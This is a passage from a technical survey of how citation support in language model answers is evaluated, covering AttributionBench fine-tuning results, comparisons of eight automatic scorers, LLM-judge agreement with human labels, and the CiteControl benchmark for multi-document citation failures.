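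AttrEval-GenSearch is the smallest set but the most carefully protected against leaks from pretraining. In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote new questions for it, looked for facts from after 2021, and labelled New Bing's answers themselves.

Li and colleagues tested eight models before and after fine-tuning. The models included TRUE and two AttrScore checkers, which Yue and colleagues had already trained on data from fact-checking, entailment, summarisation and question answering. The others were general language models, from FLAN-T5 with 770 million parameters to GPT-3.5. All eight date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, and the differences between datasets matter more here.

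### How much of the training carried over

On average, fine-tuning raised macro-F1 by 9.0 points on the in-distribution datasets and 4.6 points on the held-out ones. The held-out gain came mostly from BEGIN, where it averaged 9.9 points, compared with 2.5 on AttrEval-GenSearch and 1.0 on HAGRID. The table gives scores before and after fine-tuning for six of the eight models. GPT-3.5's untuned scores are from a version that explained its reasoning before answering.

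| Model | BEGIN | AttrEval-GenSearch | HAGRID | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-FLAN-T5 (3B) | 78.9 → 90.8 | 76.3 → 85.1 | 68.6 → 76.6 | 74.6 → 84.2 |
| FLAN-T5 (11B) | 72.3 → 90.6 | 78.1 → 85.1 | 64.5 → 67.7 | 71.6 → 81.1 |
| TRUE (11B) | 86.4 → 91.5 | 76.4 → 81.4 | 78.6 → 77.3 | 80.5 → 83.4 |
| FLAN-UL2 (20B) | 82.2 → 90.1 | 87.7 → 85.1 | 73.9 → 67.8 | 81.3 → 81.0 |
| AttrScore-Alpaca (7B) | 75.9 → 85.1 | 82.1 → 81.9 | 73.9 → 76.4 | 77.3 → 81.1 |
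| GPT-3.5 | 77.6 → 86.8 | 82.1 → 81.3 | 74.0 → 77.6 | 77.9 → 81.9 |

The two missing models are the smaller FLAN-T5 models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. In the preprint, their scores and error rates on all three held-out datasets are identical before and after tuning. This is almost certainly a copying mistake, because the same tuning raised the 770-million-parameter model's in-distribution average from 57.3 to 73.8. Li and colleagues remark that this model, once tuned, beats GPT-3.5 on the held-out datasets, but the table lists the same score for the untuned model.

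The mistake makes the 4.6-point average held-out gain uncertain. The preprint's figures, as printed, give an average of 3.7 points. The stated average could still be right if Li and colleagues calculated it from the correct scores. In that case, the two models would have gained about 9 points each on BEGIN and very little on the other datasets, much like GPT-3.5. Without the two models, the average gain is 4.9 points on the held-out datasets and 8.3 points in-distribution, so roughly 60% of the benefit carried over.

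Results for individual models are noisier. AttrEval-GenSearch has only 162 items, so a score near 82 has a standard error of about 3 points, and the small losses of GPT-3.5 and AttrScore-Alpaca on that dataset could be due to chance. All six models gained at least 5 points on BEGIN.

These gains are the differences between a checker's performance before and after tuning, so they show whether training on other datasets helps. They don't measure the transfer gap, because that would require checkers trained on BEGIN, HAGRID and AttrEval-GenSearch themselves, and AttributionBench has no training data for those.

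Tuned GPT-3.5 scored higher out-of-distribution (81.9) than in-distribution (77.7) because the in-distribution group includes ExpertQA, by far the hardest dataset. The tuned model scored 61.1 on ExpertQA and averaged 83.3 on the other three in-distribution datasets. The untuned model also scored 8 points higher on the out-of-distribution group.

No tuned checker scored above 61.8 on ExpertQA, even with 4,442 training items from that dataset. Other automatic scorers have also struggled with it. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) found that the best of eight had an AUROC of only 0.618 on ExpertQA.

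In the later paper *Document Attribution*, Rawte, Rossi and colleagues (2025) gave untuned FLAN-UL2 a short prompt asking whether the reference entails the claim. They report an average F1 of 83.4 on the held-out datasets, compared with 81.0 for the tuned model, but their error rates imply that they calculated F1 for the "supported" class alone. Converted to macro-F1, their average is about 81, so the short prompt did no better than tuning or Li and colleagues' own prompt. The same conversion lowers GPT-4o's average from 81.5 to about 78.

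### The same checker can be too lenient and too strict

FLAN-UL2's score on HAGRID fell by 6 points after tuning because the model accepted more unsupported claims, 53% compared with 43% before. It rejected about 8% of supported claims both before and after tuning.

After tuning, AttrScore-FLAN-T5 had the best average score on the held-out datasets, but it erred in opposite directions on two of them. On HAGRID, it labelled 38% of unsupported claims as supported and 8% of supported claims as unsupported. On AttrEval-GenSearch, those rates were 9% and 21%. A stricter cut-off for labelling claims as supported would therefore improve results on HAGRID but worsen them on AttrEval-GenSearch.

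Li and colleagues suggest that long evidence makes HAGRID hard for untuned models. However, the same models do better on AttributedQA, whose evidence is about as long on average. HAGRID's annotators may instead have applied a stricter standard of support, which would be a shift in the labels rather than the text. To separate these explanations, one group of annotators could relabel a sample from every dataset.

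Errors of this kind distort the citation scores of the systems being checked. Suppose that a share *p* of a system's sentences really have support, and that the checker rejects a share *m* of the supported sentences and approves a share *a* of the unsupported ones. The measured citation recall is then

measured recall = *p* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*) × *a*

Untuned TRUE, the version ALCE uses, has very different error rates on two of the datasets. On LFQA, *m* is about 36% and *a* about 2%. On HAGRID, *m* is about 14% and *a* about 29%. A system whose citations support 75% of its sentences on both datasets would therefore have a measured recall of about 49% on LFQA and 72% on HAGRID.

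Transfer gaps avoid part of this problem. If the checker makes errors at the same rates for both systems, subtracting one measured recall from the other gives

measured gap = true gap × (1 − *m* − *a*)

With TRUE's error rates on LFQA, the measured gap would be about 62% of the real gap. LFQA's questions come from ELI5, so the losses of CaLF and FineRef on ELI5 may be larger than they appear. This is a rough guide, because the LFQA answers came from other models using other documents, and the formula applies to recall, not F1. On ExpertQA, the measured gap would be only about 10% of the real gap, so a real improvement of 20 points in recall would show up as about 2 points.

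### What the checkers missed

To find out why checkers fail, Li and colleagues read 321 wrong judgments by untuned GPT-3.5 and the reasoning it gave for each. In 66% of them, GPT-3.5 had missed a detail or drawn the wrong inference. For example, it accepted the claim that a man "became a traitor" because the evidence described a party leader who had fallen out of favour with the regime.

When GPT-3.5 wrongly approved a claim, it had overlooked a detail in the claim in 43% of cases and made an unjustified inference in 41%. When it wrongly rejected one, it had overlooked or misread a detail in the evidence in 46% of cases and failed to make a simple inference or summary in 39%.

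Another 26.8% of the errors arose because the human annotators had seen more than the model. Annotators usually read the whole web page and judged an answer's claims in order, while the model got one claim and an extract from the page. Some extracts were too short or ambiguous to show whether the claim was supported, and some labels looked wrong when judged from the extract alone. A better model can't fix these errors without the missing text. Training on these labels could also teach a checker to approve claims that the extract doesn't support. That might explain why FLAN-UL2 became more lenient on HAGRID after training, but the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 became slightly less lenient there after the same training.

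The boundary between the two groups of errors is not always clear. One claim was that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. According to the evidence, by 2026 Ireland would not have played in the finals since a campaign 24 years earlier. 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so the annotator was right and GPT-3.5 failed to do the subtraction. Li and colleagues nevertheless count this as a labelling problem because they think the extract can't support the claim.

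The percentages also do not represent errors in general, because Li and colleagues sampled up to about 50 errors from each dataset and, for the four larger datasets, picked equal numbers of wrong approvals and wrong rejections. ExpertQA therefore makes up a much smaller share of the sample than of all the errors.

Li and colleagues tried two simple remedies, but neither helped much. Giving GPT-3.5 the question or the full answer along with the claim left its scores unchanged or lowered them. When given the question, it sometimes rejected a supported claim because the claim did not answer the question well. Stricter and more detailed instructions mostly replaced wrong approvals with wrong rejections.

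### From synthetic citations to real ones

Hand-labelled claims are expensive, so some researchers generate training data for checkers automatically. In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built CAQA, a set of 161,174 synthetic examples labelled as supportive, partially supportive, contradictory or irrelevant. They generated the examples from Freebase, a database of facts that each link two things, such as an actor and a film.

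1. The program takes a question with a known answer in Freebase. It often adds a condition, so that answering requires several facts.
2. It collects the facts that establish the answer. These become a supportive citation.
3. To create a faulty citation, it edits the facts. Deleting one gives partial support, and replacing the answer with something else of the same type gives a contradiction. For an irrelevant citation, it picks different facts about the same subject.
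4. ChatGPT turns the facts into a passage and the answer into a full sentence.

In one example of partial support, the answer says Heath Ledger played Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the cited passage says only that he starred in the film.

Five models tuned on CAQA gave the right label for 93% to 94% of its test examples, compared with 63% for untuned GPT-4. They scored lower, between 82% and 85%, when the answer depended on a chain of facts from several citations.

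Some of this skill disappeared when Hu and colleagues changed the task but kept the data. They took 200 partially supportive examples, split each answer into facts, and used the checkers to identify which facts were supported. Human annotators labeled 58% of the facts as supported. Three checkers tuned on CAQA labeled only 18% or 19% as supported, while untuned GPT-4 labeled 84%. Among the checkers, TRUE, which had not been trained on CAQA, came closest to the human figure, at 44%.

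To test checkers on real answers, Hu and colleagues labelled 215 examples from ALCE by hand with the same four labels and called the set ALCE-FineGrained. Vicuna-13B, an open model tuned on CAQA, scored 0.93 on the synthetic test set but only 0.38 on ALCE-FineGrained. One of the AttrScore checkers scored 0.36 there, even though it has no label for partial support and so gets all those cases wrong. With 215 examples, the 0.02 difference between the two could easily be chance.

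Part of the 55-point drop is probably due to difficulty. Real answers are likely harder to judge than passages that one program generated from a fixed set of edits, and a model trained on 137,000 such passages can learn patterns specific to that program. When Hu and colleagues trained the tuned Vicuna-13B further on a small number of ALCE-FineGrained examples, its score rose by 14 points to 0.52. This gain better indicates how much the checker's score suffered from not having seen the target data, though more examples might have raised it further.

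Reducing the four labels to "supported" and "not supported" made the task easier. With two labels, an 11-billion-parameter T5 model tuned on CAQA judged 63% of the examples correctly, compared with 54% for TRUE. TRUE's result is surprisingly low, given how often human annotators agreed with it when Gao and colleagues checked ALCE's scores. Hu and colleagues may have had more borderline cases in their sample or applied a different standard of support.

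## Eight automatic citation scorers compared across datasets

AttributionBench mostly tested large trained models. Developers who want to score citations can also use much cheaper tools, and may well pick one because it did well in someone else's tests. To find out whether such results are a reliable guide, Ding and colleagues ran eight automatic scorers on AttributionBench's four in-distribution test sets and looked for one that did well on all of them.

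### How the scorers work

Each scorer takes a claim and its cited passage and returns a number, which should be higher when the passage supports the claim. For example, an answer might state "The bridge opened in 1932" and cite a passage that reads "The first cars crossed the bridge in 1932, nine years after work began."

- Word overlap, or Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words the texts share by the number of distinct words in both together. Here that is 4/13, or about 0.31. A claim that the bridge *closed* in 1932 would get the same score.
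- Embedding similarity compares the two texts as dense retrievers do, through lists of numbers. It mainly detects a common topic. Ding and colleagues used two embedding models, MiniLM and MPNet, and a blend of MiniLM with word overlap.
- BERTScore works word by word. It pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, taking context into account, and averages the similarities.
- Ding and colleagues tested two entailment models. One learned from MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs. The other also learned from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.
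- MiniCheck is a small model built specifically to check claims against documents.

Real errors with human labels are too scarce to train a checker like MiniCheck, so Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, had GPT-4 write the training examples:

1. A language model splits a claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish the fact only when read together.
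3. GPT-4 turns all the sentences into a document, which supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence left out, so that the claim usually loses its support. The program keeps this document only if a further check confirms the loss.

Another method starts from human-written documents and deletes one sentence at a time. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, to which Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. The resulting model, MiniCheck, has 770 million parameters. Its balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones) averaged 74.7% across ten datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

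### No scorer stayed near the top

Ding and colleagues counted a scorer as transferring if it stayed within the 95% confidence interval of the best scorer on every dataset. None of the eight scorers met this criterion. The table gives their AUROCs, including those on HAGRID, which Ding and colleagues used as a separate check.

| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA | HAGRID |
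|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.634 | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.539 | 0.752 |
| MiniLM | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.800 | 0.608 | 0.719 |
| MPNet | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.779 | **0.618** | 0.750 |
| Blend | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.828 | 0.603 | 0.722 |
| BERTScore | 0.692 | **0.909** | **0.838** | 0.569 | 0.793 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | **0.904** | 0.531 | 0.822 | 0.565 | **0.800** |
| Entailment (FEVER) | 0.897 | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.608 | 0.787 |
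| MiniCheck | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.783 | 0.577 | 0.791 |

The MNLI model is the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA but close to chance on LFQA. BERTScore ranks second to last on AttributedQA but first on LFQA. Of the 28 possible pairs of scorers, 23 reverse their order between the two datasets. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because a harder dataset would lower all the scores but leave their order roughly the same.

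Ding and colleagues attribute 61% of the variation in scores across the four main datasets to some datasets being harder for every scorer, and 35% to particular scorers suiting particular datasets. A significance test that holds difficulty fixed gives a borderline result (p = 0.053). However, BERTScore and the MNLI model clearly differ on LFQA, with a gap of 0.378 (confidence interval 0.238 to 0.500), even though LFQA has only 168 test items.

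Plain word overlap scores 0.802 on LFQA, so supported sentences there must tend to share much more wording with the evidence than unsupported ones do. This helps scorers that measure resemblance, but they do badly when a false claim closely resembles its evidence, as in VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset of short, edited claims. There they all scored between 0.59 and 0.63, while the entailment models and MiniCheck scored between 0.81 and 0.89.

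Trained checkers also rely on how closely a claim's wording matches its source. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five of them, including GPT-4-turbo and three versions of MiniCheck. The checkers often rejected supported claims that paraphrased the source heavily and accepted unsupported claims that copied most of its wording. A system that writes in its own words could therefore get a lower citation score than one that copies.

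The collapse on LFQA is specific to one entailment model, since the FEVER model scored 0.720 there. TRUE, the entailment model ALCE uses, had a macro-F1 of 80.4 on LFQA when Li and colleagues tested it without further training. But TRUE appears to be the model that Tang and colleagues list as T5-NLI-Mixed, which reached a balanced accuracy of only 61.8% on claims from LFQA in their tests. Macro-F1 and balanced accuracy should be nearly equal when half the claims are supported, as in AttributionBench. The two teams used different samples and may have fed long evidence to the model differently, so a checker's result may not carry over from one study to another even when both use the same source.

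### What length does and does not explain

LFQA has the longest evidence of the four datasets, with an average of 321 words in 14 sentences. AttributedQA averages 103 words in four sentences. Doubling the MNLI model's input limit from 256 to 512 tokens made almost no difference (0.531 against 0.527), so its result on LFQA is probably not due to the ends of long passages being cut off.

Ding and colleagues then compared claims whose evidence was of similar length, between 89 and 180 words. On these claims, the MNLI model still scored 0.934 for AttributedQA and 0.597 for ExpertQA. Within a single dataset, shorter evidence raised scores only a little, by 0.06 on LFQA and 0.09 on ExpertQA.

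Long answers are not the cause either. HAGRID's claims are about as long as LFQA's, and the MNLI model is again the best scorer there, at 0.800, though BERTScore and MiniCheck are within 0.01 of it. But HAGRID's evidence consists of short quotations, so long evidence could still be the problem. A model trained mostly on pairs of short texts may struggle to combine a dozen sentences. However, length has only a small effect within LFQA, which suggests that this is not the full explanation. Trimming LFQA's evidence to the relevant sentences and rescoring the same claims would test the effect of long evidence directly.

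Splitting long evidence creates a separate problem. Checkers with a short input limit often split a document into chunks and accept a claim if any one chunk supports it. Godbole and Jia applied this method to a version of MiniCheck that can read whole documents. On eight of 11 datasets, splitting changed the verdict from supported to unsupported for over 10% of the claims that drew their wording from more than one chunk.

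### What a wrong choice costs

A developer with no labels for a new dataset might choose the scorer with the best average on existing ones. Ding and colleagues tested this rule by hiding one of the four datasets, choosing the scorer with the best average on the other three, and applying it to the hidden one. Regret is the AUROC lost by using the chosen scorer instead of the best one for that dataset.

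With AttributedQA held out, BERTScore has the highest average on the other three datasets, (0.909 + 0.838 + 0.569) / 3 = 0.772. But it scores only 0.692 on AttributedQA, where the MNLI model scores 0.904, so the regret from choosing BERTScore is 0.904 − 0.692 = 0.212.

| Hidden dataset | Scorer chosen | Its AUROC | Best AUROC | Regret | Regret with MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.212 | 0.020 |
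| LFQA | Entailment (MNLI) | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.378 | 0.057 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | MiniCheck | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

The rule's mean regret is 0.172, while always using MiniCheck gives 0.044 (0.043 from the rounded figures in the table). Always using any one of the eight scorers would have beaten the rule, since even word overlap, which has the highest mean regret of the eight, scores 0.119. The rule does badly because AttributedQA and LFQA favour opposite scorers, so hiding one of them tilts the average towards the scorers that fail on it. A more cautious rule, which picks the scorer with the smallest worst-case regret on the three visible datasets, made the same four choices.

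MiniCheck's 0.044 is somewhat optimistic because Ding and colleagues identified MiniCheck as the safest choice after seeing all four datasets. They also tested the scorers on eight other datasets from Tang and colleagues' benchmark, covering summaries and other generated text. Again, no scorer was best on every dataset. The MNLI model's results ranged from 0.494 to 0.946, but MiniCheck was best on four of the eight and had a mean regret of only 0.015.

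Among the six scorers with results listed for these datasets, choosing by average would have picked MiniCheck every time and also lost only 0.015. The rule therefore failed on AttributionBench largely because it averaged over just three datasets. When either AttributedQA or LFQA is hidden, the other strongly influences the average, and nothing offsets it. With more datasets, the average may be a reasonable way to choose a default scorer, but it still can't rule out a bad result on a particular new dataset. MiniCheck's largest loss among the eight was 0.099, on news summaries.

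### Asking a language model to judge

Many developers skip these scorers and ask a strong language model whether the passage supports the claim. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rate support from 0 to 1 for 120 claims from each dataset, half of them supported. It returned no usable score for 72 of the 480 claims (15%), and the saved records don't show whether it refused, ran out of space or hit a technical error. The table gives its AUROC on the claims it scored and on all claims with missing scores set to 0.50.

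| Dataset | Opus 4.8, scored claims | Opus 4.8, gaps filled | MiniCheck | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.918 | 0.892 | 0.884 | 0.904 |
| LFQA | 0.878 | 0.859 | 0.852 | 0.909 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.794 | 0.763 | 0.783 | 0.838 |
| ExpertQA | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.577 | 0.618 |

The judge did not collapse on any dataset, but it cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers, and its scores can change from run to run. With the gaps filled, it was about level with MiniCheck on three datasets and clearly better only on ExpertQA, where all the cheaper scorers are weak. These comparisons are rough because the automatic scorers were run on the full datasets and the judge only on a sample. The judge also received only the first 1,500 characters of the evidence (roughly 250 words). LFQA's evidence is longer than that on average, so the judge might do better there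 with the full text.

In a separate test, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 claims as supported or not. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.832 between the two models but only about 0.47 between the models and human labels. If both labels are equally common, that means agreement on about 92% and 74% of claims. The models matched the human label 93% and 88% of the time on AttributedQA, but only 58% and 63% of the time on ExpertQA. Agreement between the two models is therefore weak evidence that either matches human judgment.

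When human assessors and an automatic scorer disagree, the humans may sometimes be wrong. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with trained assessors on answers from 45 systems. When the assessors worked from scratch, they gave the same label as GPT-4o (full, partial or no support) in 56% of cases. Another person then relabelled a sample of the disagreements without relying on either label. Where the original assessor had worked from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. Some assessors had overlooked a supporting sentence in the middle of a passage.

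Another language model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o more than the independent annotator did (kappa 0.60 against 0.29). So language models probably share labelling tendencies as well as catching real human errors. Both models labelled about half of the disputed pairs "partial support", whereas the annotator labelled half of them "full support".

Some other studies find much closer agreement with humans. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which checks clinical claims against word-for-word quotations, a language model judge agreed with two annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.86 and 0.81, compared with 0.85 between the annotators). In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges each agreed with one annotator on at least 90% of claims, though some agreed less often with another annotator. But in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*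 (2026), a judge and a group of researchers agreed on only 69% of claims.

Whether the judge is too lenient or too strict also varies. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, 85% of the disagreements came from the judge accepting a claim that a researcher would not fully accept. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the judge was stricter in every disagreement. Applying a fixed correction for leniency would therefore make some scores less accurate.

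### Label a sample of the target data first

Ding and colleagues recommend the following procedure for a new dataset:

1. Decide what the score should measure.
2. Have people label a representative sample of the target data.
3. Compare several scorers on that sample.
4. Choose one, and report its uncertainty and any items it could not score.

The choice in step 1 can matter as much as the choice of model. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) had people rate citations from 1 to 5, taking into account redundant citations and whether the search results contained a better source. A standard entailment-based score correlated with these ratings at 0.41 for individual statements. GPT-4o reached about 0.45 when prompted to judge only support, and 0.71 when given instructions modelled on the annotators' task.

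The labels in step 2 also need care. After *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous items from a collection of fact-checking datasets, four checkers with similar scores, including MiniCheck, ranked in a different order.

A small labeled sample is enough to identify a scorer that performs very poorly, but not to find the best one. With 50 supported and 50 unsupported claims, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about ±0.09. That is precise enough to detect a failure as severe as the MNLI model's on LFQA, but usually not to separate BERTScore from MiniCheck there. Even LFQA's full 168 items did not separate them reliably (p = 0.127). All of the audit's datasets with human support labels are in English, so the audit provides no basis for choosing a scorer for another language without labels in that language.

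Unlike AUROC, a citation score depends on a cut-off, sometimes heavily. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied five checkers to the same AI-written research answers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. On a labelled scientific dataset, the three checkers that give graded scores had nearly equal AUROCs, between 0.87 and 0.90, but at their usual cut-offs one accepted 90% of the supported claims and another only 25%.

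Goo and colleagues set the cut-off from labelled examples of *unsupported* citations. Sort the scores of *n* such citations from lowest to highest, choose a tolerated miss rate α, and flag every new citation that scores no higher than the *k*-th of them, where

*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 labelled citations and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, *k* is 90. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible places in the ranking, so the rule catches it with a probability of at least 90%. This holds for any scorer, although a poor one will also flag many good citations. The labelled citations must resemble those the system will process in use, so Goo and colleagues advise recalibrating on unsupported citations from the target field.

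A developer who mainly wants an accurate estimate of a system's error rate is better off tuning the scorer's cut-off for that purpose. Godbole and Jia set the cut-off using labelled claims from one system, then estimated the error rates of five others. On answers to web search questions, tuning for accurate estimates reduced the average error from 14.4 percentage points to 3.4, while tuning for the highest balanced accuracy increased it to 20.2.

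### From single claims to whole systems

Ding and colleagues audited judgments of individual claims. They did not test whether using the wrong scorer would rank a worse citing system above a better one. It would not necessarily do so, because errors that affect all systems equally leave their order unchanged.

Godbole and Jia used checkers to compare pairs of systems on eight datasets. They counted a pair as misjudged if the checker found a significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that the labels showed. GPT-4-turbo misjudged 26% of pairs and the best MiniCheck model 20%. No checker significantly preferred a system that humans had found significantly worse, but each dataset included at most six systems, often of similar quality, so there were few chances to observe such a reversal.

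At TREC, the GPT-4o and human rankings of up to 45 systems had a Kendall correlation above 0.79. The two rankings ordered roughly nine out of ten pairs of systems the same way, even though the individual labels often differed.

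## Citing when the answer must be pieced together: CiteControl

A researcher who already knows which documents establish an answer can score its citations without an automatic checker. This is most useful when the evidence spans several documents, because checkers do badly there. In tests by Hu and colleagues, untuned GPT-4o correctly labelled only 47% of claims that combined several facts about a shared subject. In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) built CiteControl, a benchmark of questions with known answers and evidence. It compares how well models cite when one document is enough and when they have to combine several.

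### Wrong answers and incomplete citations

Suppose a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Retrieved document 2 states that Kinshasa is the capital, and document 4 reports a coup there on 28 March 2004.

If the model answers "1960", no document supports the answer, so no citation could be right. Buchmann and Gurevych call this a response failure. If the model answers "28 March 2004" but cites documents 3 and 4, the answer is right but a reader can't confirm that the coup was in the capital, which is a citation failure. The model succeeds only if it gives the right date and cites documents 2 and 4. ALCE gives both failures a citation recall of 0, although they need different fixes.

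CiteControl covers three types of reasoning:

- **single:** one document is enough
- **multi-hop:** the answer depends on a chain of facts, as in the Kinshasa example
- **intersection:** the model combines facts that don't form a chain, for example by working out the time between two events

The benchmark also records whether the answer appears word for word in each document. Document 4 contains the date, so its link to the answer is explicit. Document 2 is just as necessary, but its link is implicit because it doesn't mention the date.

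### Keeping memorised answers out

The questions come from four datasets, and each question has about 20 documents to choose from.

| Dataset | Documents needed | Reasoning | Where the answer appears word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | 1 | single | in the document |
| BoolQ-M | 1 | single | nowhere (the answer is yes or no) |
| MuSiQue | 2 to 4 | multi-hop | in the last document of the chain |
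| NeoQA, two-hop | 2 | multi-hop | in the last document of the chain |
| NeoQA, time-span | 2 | intersection | nowhere |

A model that remembers an answer from training may not need the documents, so three of the datasets use material it is unlikely to have seen. Under the guidelines in *RepliQA* (2024), annotators had to base answers on the linked document and not on outside knowledge. Its human-written documents came out in five batches between June 2024 and June 2025, and CiteControl tests models on the last batch. For BoolQ-M, Buchmann and Gurevych used a language model to replace the people and places in an older set of yes/no questions with fictional ones, without changing the correct answers.

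Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) went further and built *NeoQA* from fictional news. GPT-4o wrote timelines of ten events each, and the team checked names against Wikipedia to screen out well-known people and organisations. To stop the model from retelling a real story under new names, they had it propose several incompatible next events and picked one at random. GPT-4o then wrote news articles and questions about the events. The team discarded 42.5% of the questions because GPT-4o couldn't answer them from the facts meant to be sufficient. On a sample of 350 items, the majority vote of three annotators matched the reference answer 94% of the time.

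MuSiQue uses real Wikipedia paragraphs. Its questions chain simpler ones together, so that the answer to one appears in the next, as in "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" (*MuSiQue*, 2021). According to *ConRAG* (2026), which uses the same 2,417 questions as CiteControl's test, 1,252 need two paragraphs, 760 need three and 405 need four.

To see how much the models already knew, Buchmann and Gurevych also asked the questions without any documents. GPT-5.2 answered 83% of the original yes/no questions correctly, but only 45% of the versions with fictional names, which is no better than guessing. On MuSiQue, its answers scored 36.0 for word overlap with the reference answers, compared with 75.8 when it had the documents, so memory still helps on that dataset.

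On NeoQA, GPT-5.2 chose the right answer 47% of the time without any articles, compared with 17% for random guessing among six options. Since the events are fictional, the model must have used clues in the questions and options. A correct answer on NeoQA therefore does not prove that the model used both articles.

### Filtered recall at *k*

CiteControl's main score, filtered recall at *k*, leaves out every question that the model answered wrongly. For yes/no and multiple-choice questions, the answer must match exactly. For the others, its word overlap with the reference must exceed 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each remaining question,

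recall = needed documents among the first *k* citations / all needed documents

Here *k* is the number of needed documents plus one. The Kinshasa question needs two documents, so *k* is 3, and an answer that cites documents 3 and 4 has a recall of 1/2. The limit stops a model from scoring well by citing everything, but one surplus citation does not lower recall. Saxena and colleagues measure recall this way, which differs from ALCE's method.

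The filter can change the results considerably. In an earlier version of the experiments, Qwen3-4B's recall on NeoQA was 54.9 over all questions and 76.3 over those it answered correctly. But with the filter, each model is scored on a different set of questions. A stronger model answers more of the hard questions correctly, which probably lowers its recall relative to a weaker model's.

### What larger models fix

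Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models, giving each a few worked examples and instructions to cite the documents needed for the answer. The table shows filtered recall for seven of them.

| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 94.5 | 96.1 | 40.9 | 53.0 |
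| Qwen3-8B | 98.6 | 99.8 | 68.0 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |

Citing a single document is nearly solved for all but the smallest models, but citing several is not. Size alone doesn't explain which models do it well. Llama-3.3-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B but does no better on MuSiQue or NeoQA. The Qwen3 and GPT models write out their reasoning before answering and the Llama models don't, which may account for some of Qwen3-8B's lead over the Llama model of the same size. The families differ in many other ways, though, so a proper test would compare the same model with reasoning on and off.

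GPT-5.2's recall of 93.8 on NeoQA overstates how often its citations are complete. It answered 96.1% of the 1,157 questions correctly, or about 1,112, and 138 of those answers (about 12%) had incomplete citations. That is twice the share that the recall figure suggests, because an answer that cites one of two needed articles still earns half credit. On MuSiQue, 504 correct answers had incomplete citations, which is about 21% of all 2,417 questions. The share of correct answers is higher, because GPT-5.2 did not answer every question correctly.

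### Why documents go missing

When citation failures occurred on MuSiQue, the models usually cited too few documents. This was true of all 18 models, with GPT-5.2 one document short on average and Llama-3.1-8B 1.3 short. The documents they did cite were mostly correct, and about 89% of GPT-5.2's citations in the failed cases were to needed documents. On NeoQA, 17 of the 18 models also cited too few, but wrong citations were more common.

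The documents that models fail to cite tend to come from early in the chain. Recall is highest for the document that contains the answer and drops sharply for the documents leading to it. An implicit link between document and answer does not by itself explain this drop, since most models cite almost perfectly on BoolQ-M, where no document contains the words of the answer.

Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that an explicit link to one document distracts models from the others. NeoQA allows a fairly controlled comparison because its two question types use the same fictional news. Most models had higher recall on time-span questions, where neither article states the answer, than on two-hop questions, where one does. A model that finds the answer in one article may cite only that article.

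It could also be reasonable for a model to leave some facts uncited. Most readers might accept without a citation that Kinshasa is the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. This could excuse some missing citations on MuSiQue, but not on NeoQA, where the facts are fictional and nobody can know them in advance.

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, found similar omissions in other recent models. They hid two sentences in long stretches of book text, one saying that a character was vegan and the other that brandade is a fish dish, and then asked who could not eat brandade. Across questions like this, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the sentence about the character 65% of the time and the one about the food or drink only 21% of the time. GPT-5 cited them 95% and 99% of the time. Here, Sonnet's general knowledge may well explain its omissions.

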